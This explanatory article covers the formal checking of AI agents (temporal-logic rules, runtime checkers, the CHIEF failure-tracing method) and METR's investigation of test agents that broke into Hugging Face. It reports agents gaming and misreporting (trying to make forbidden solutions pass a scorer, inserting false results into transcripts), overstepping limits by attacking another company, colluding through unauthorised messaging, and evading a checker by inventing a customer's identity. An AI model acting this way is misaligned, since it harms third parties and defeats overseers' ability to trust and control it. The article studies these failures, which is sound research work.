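Checking a system is easier than comparing two in one respect. Somebody can write down the intended goal, so only the system's side of the comparison has to come from evidence. Researchers often write the intended goal as rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Its basic operators include F ("at some point"), G ("at every point") and U ("until"). Two rules for an agent that buys coffee at a shop might be:

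F has_coffee

¬take_coffee U pay

The first rule requires the agent to get coffee at some point. The second requires it not to take any until it has paid (¬ means "not"). A program can go through the log step by step and report whether each rule holds. If the logged steps are "go to the shop, take the coffee, pay", the agent has met the first rule and broken the second.

The second rule contains a mistake. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the second event to happen eventually, so the rule also says that the agent must pay. If the shop is closed and the agent goes home empty-handed, it breaks the rule without having done anything wrong. The correct version adds an exception for runs in which the agent never takes any coffee:

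(¬take_coffee U pay) or G ¬take_coffee

Language models can translate ordinary instructions into formal languages, but they make mistakes of this kind too. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to describe tasks in a formal planning language. It followed the grammar in 96.1% of cases but got the meaning right in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but if the rule is wrong, a checking program can still pass an unsafe run, and the formal proof will make people more confident than they should be.

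Some intentions, such as most of the guidance in Claude's constitution, are equally hard to express as rules about events and as diagrams.

### Checking logs, graphs and code

Developers can apply such rules to different things:

- **Logs.** A program can check a log after the run or check each action just before the agent takes it. AgentSpec, one system of the second kind, prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents.
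- **Graphs.** A program can check the graph of which component may run after which, before anyone starts the agent. AgentProof did this for 18 agent workflows. It found structural defects in 27% of them, and 55% broke a rule about human approval.
- **Code.** A language model can write a program along with statements of what must be true before and after each part runs. A verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies these statements. DafnyPro, which works this way, produced correct proofs for 86% of the problems on one benchmark.

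Checking one finished log takes little computation, because the program only has to read it once. Proving that an agent will always follow a rule is much harder, because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among four actions at each step has 4^5 = 1,024 possible runs of five steps, but about 10^18 of thirty steps. Checking tools save work by treating runs that reach the same state as one, but a language agent's state includes everything in its prompt, so its runs rarely reach exactly the same state.

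According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Software repairs can take hundreds, and none of the studies they reviewed exhaustively checked plans that long. AgentProof can check graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only because the graph leaves out what the agents write and is complete before they start. Most agents now decide what to do as they go, so no such graph exists in advance.

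Checking each action as it comes up avoids this limit, but safe actions don't always complete the task. In one study of customer-service agents, a program blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the program blocked one route, the agents often found another unsafe one, such as inventing a customer's identity to get past a security check.

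Another system, Agent-C, had better results because it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of just blocking it. With GPT-5, it raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. Both findings come from single studies in narrow settings. Dantas and colleagues rate seven of the nine main claims they assess at the lowest level of certainty, so these figures could change substantially with more research.

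Even a perfect check of this kind covers only what the agent does, not why, so it could not distinguish the two coding assistants with identical records.

### Tracing a failure with CHIEF

A failed check shows where a problem became visible, which may be well after it began. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several language agents work on a task that requires something within a five-minute walk. The failure appears at step 19, but the cause might be the coordinating agent's instructions at step 14 or the web-browsing agent's failure to apply the walking-distance condition at step 16.

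Their system, CHIEF, uses a language model to turn the log into a hierarchy and then searches it for the original mistake:

1. The model divides the log into subtasks, using two worked examples of similar tasks as a guide. It then compares the subtasks with the log and corrects any that don't match.
2. Within each subtask, it records what each agent observed, thought and did, and what resulted.
3. It adds links between subtasks, between agents, and between steps where one used another's output.
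4. For each subtask, it writes down the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to look for and what would count as success.
5. Starting from the last subtask, it looks for subtasks that did not meet these criteria, then for the agents responsible, and then for the particular steps.
6. It rules out steps that merely passed on an earlier error, and errors that an agent later corrected.

Steps 1 to 4 produce something close to a goal tree, with subtasks as the subgoals. Step 5 compares this tree with what happened.

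Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human experts identified the agent and step responsible. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and 126 from systems assembled by a program. The table compares CHIEF with choosing at random, with giving a language model the whole log in one prompt, and with FAMAS, which reruns the task many times and looks for statistical patterns. Except in the last row, the methods that used a language model also had the correct answer to the original task.

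| Method | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step | Other systems: right agent | Other systems: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log in one prompt | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| CHIEF without the correct answer | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |

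CHIEF usually found the right agent, but on the Magentic-One runs, which are longer, it missed the right step about 70% of the time. FAMAS found the right step more often in those runs, but it used about eight times as much text. CHIEF is therefore more useful in debugging for deciding where to look than for identifying the mistake.

These results depended on the success criteria and the rules for excluding inherited errors as well as on the hierarchy. With the graph but not the search procedure, the language model found the right agent in 37.9% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 50.0% when it was given the plain log. It found the right step more often, in 19.0% of runs compared with 5.2%.

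CHIEF's causal claims also rest on a language model's judgement. The researchers define a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the run succeed, but CHIEF does not test this by correcting the step and rerunning the task. An invented link in the graph could therefore misdirect the whole search. The method looks for a single mistake, so it may not work when many small ones add up to a failure. Its worked examples come from the same two collections as the test tasks. The researchers excluded the task being tested from the examples, but results on unfamiliar kinds of task could still be worse.

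### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the agents' main motive.

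METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

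Many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible by accident. The agents had found another way to produce the answers, but the instructions ruled it out, and they believed that the scorer, the program that graded them, would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained that way. METR's account of their purpose amounts to a goal-to-step structure:

- Get a passing score on an impossible task
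  - Make a forbidden solution look legitimate to the scorer
    - Find out how the scorer works
      - Search Hugging Face for its code and for records of earlier evaluations

The second line depends on a false belief. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. A causal diagram of the real task would show no reason to learn about the scorer, let alone attack another company, so explaining the attack requires a diagram of what the agents believed.

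### The evidence about motive

To find out what the agents wanted, METR had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each could have more than one motive:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
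| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts alone don't show which of the first two motives mattered more, because at least 86 of the agents must have had both. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal, which also suggests that understanding the scorer mattered more.

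A tidy goal tree makes an agent with no clear plan look more deliberate than it was. METR found that some agents had no clear plan and often joined the attack in the vague hope of finding something worth sharing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, in order to get information for the others. Several of these agents thought their own chances were already close to zero, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover whether this explains their behaviour.

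Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that another AI agent, not a human, supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face. This fits the start of the attack, since METR traced the search for a way into the site to one agent's request. But only a quarter of the 100 agents appeared to join because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most also had their own reasons for taking up the goal.

### How confident the investigators were

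METR's records were nearly complete. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had, or to a script it had written. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had inserted false results into about 7% of the transcripts, but all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They also found no sign that agents had altered their written reasoning to mislead the scorer.

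The interpretation is less certain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They say that the classification of motives may contain errors, as they did not have time to check it in detail.

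They are therefore more confident in some claims than in others. They report strong evidence that agents often knew their behaviour was unintended, because the agents said so in their reasoning. They are more cautious about the main motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning about the scorer. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced the agents.

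Telling the same agents how the scorer really worked could test the explanation more directly. Those that had joined to learn about the scorer should then lose interest in Hugging Face. The investigators could not try this on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
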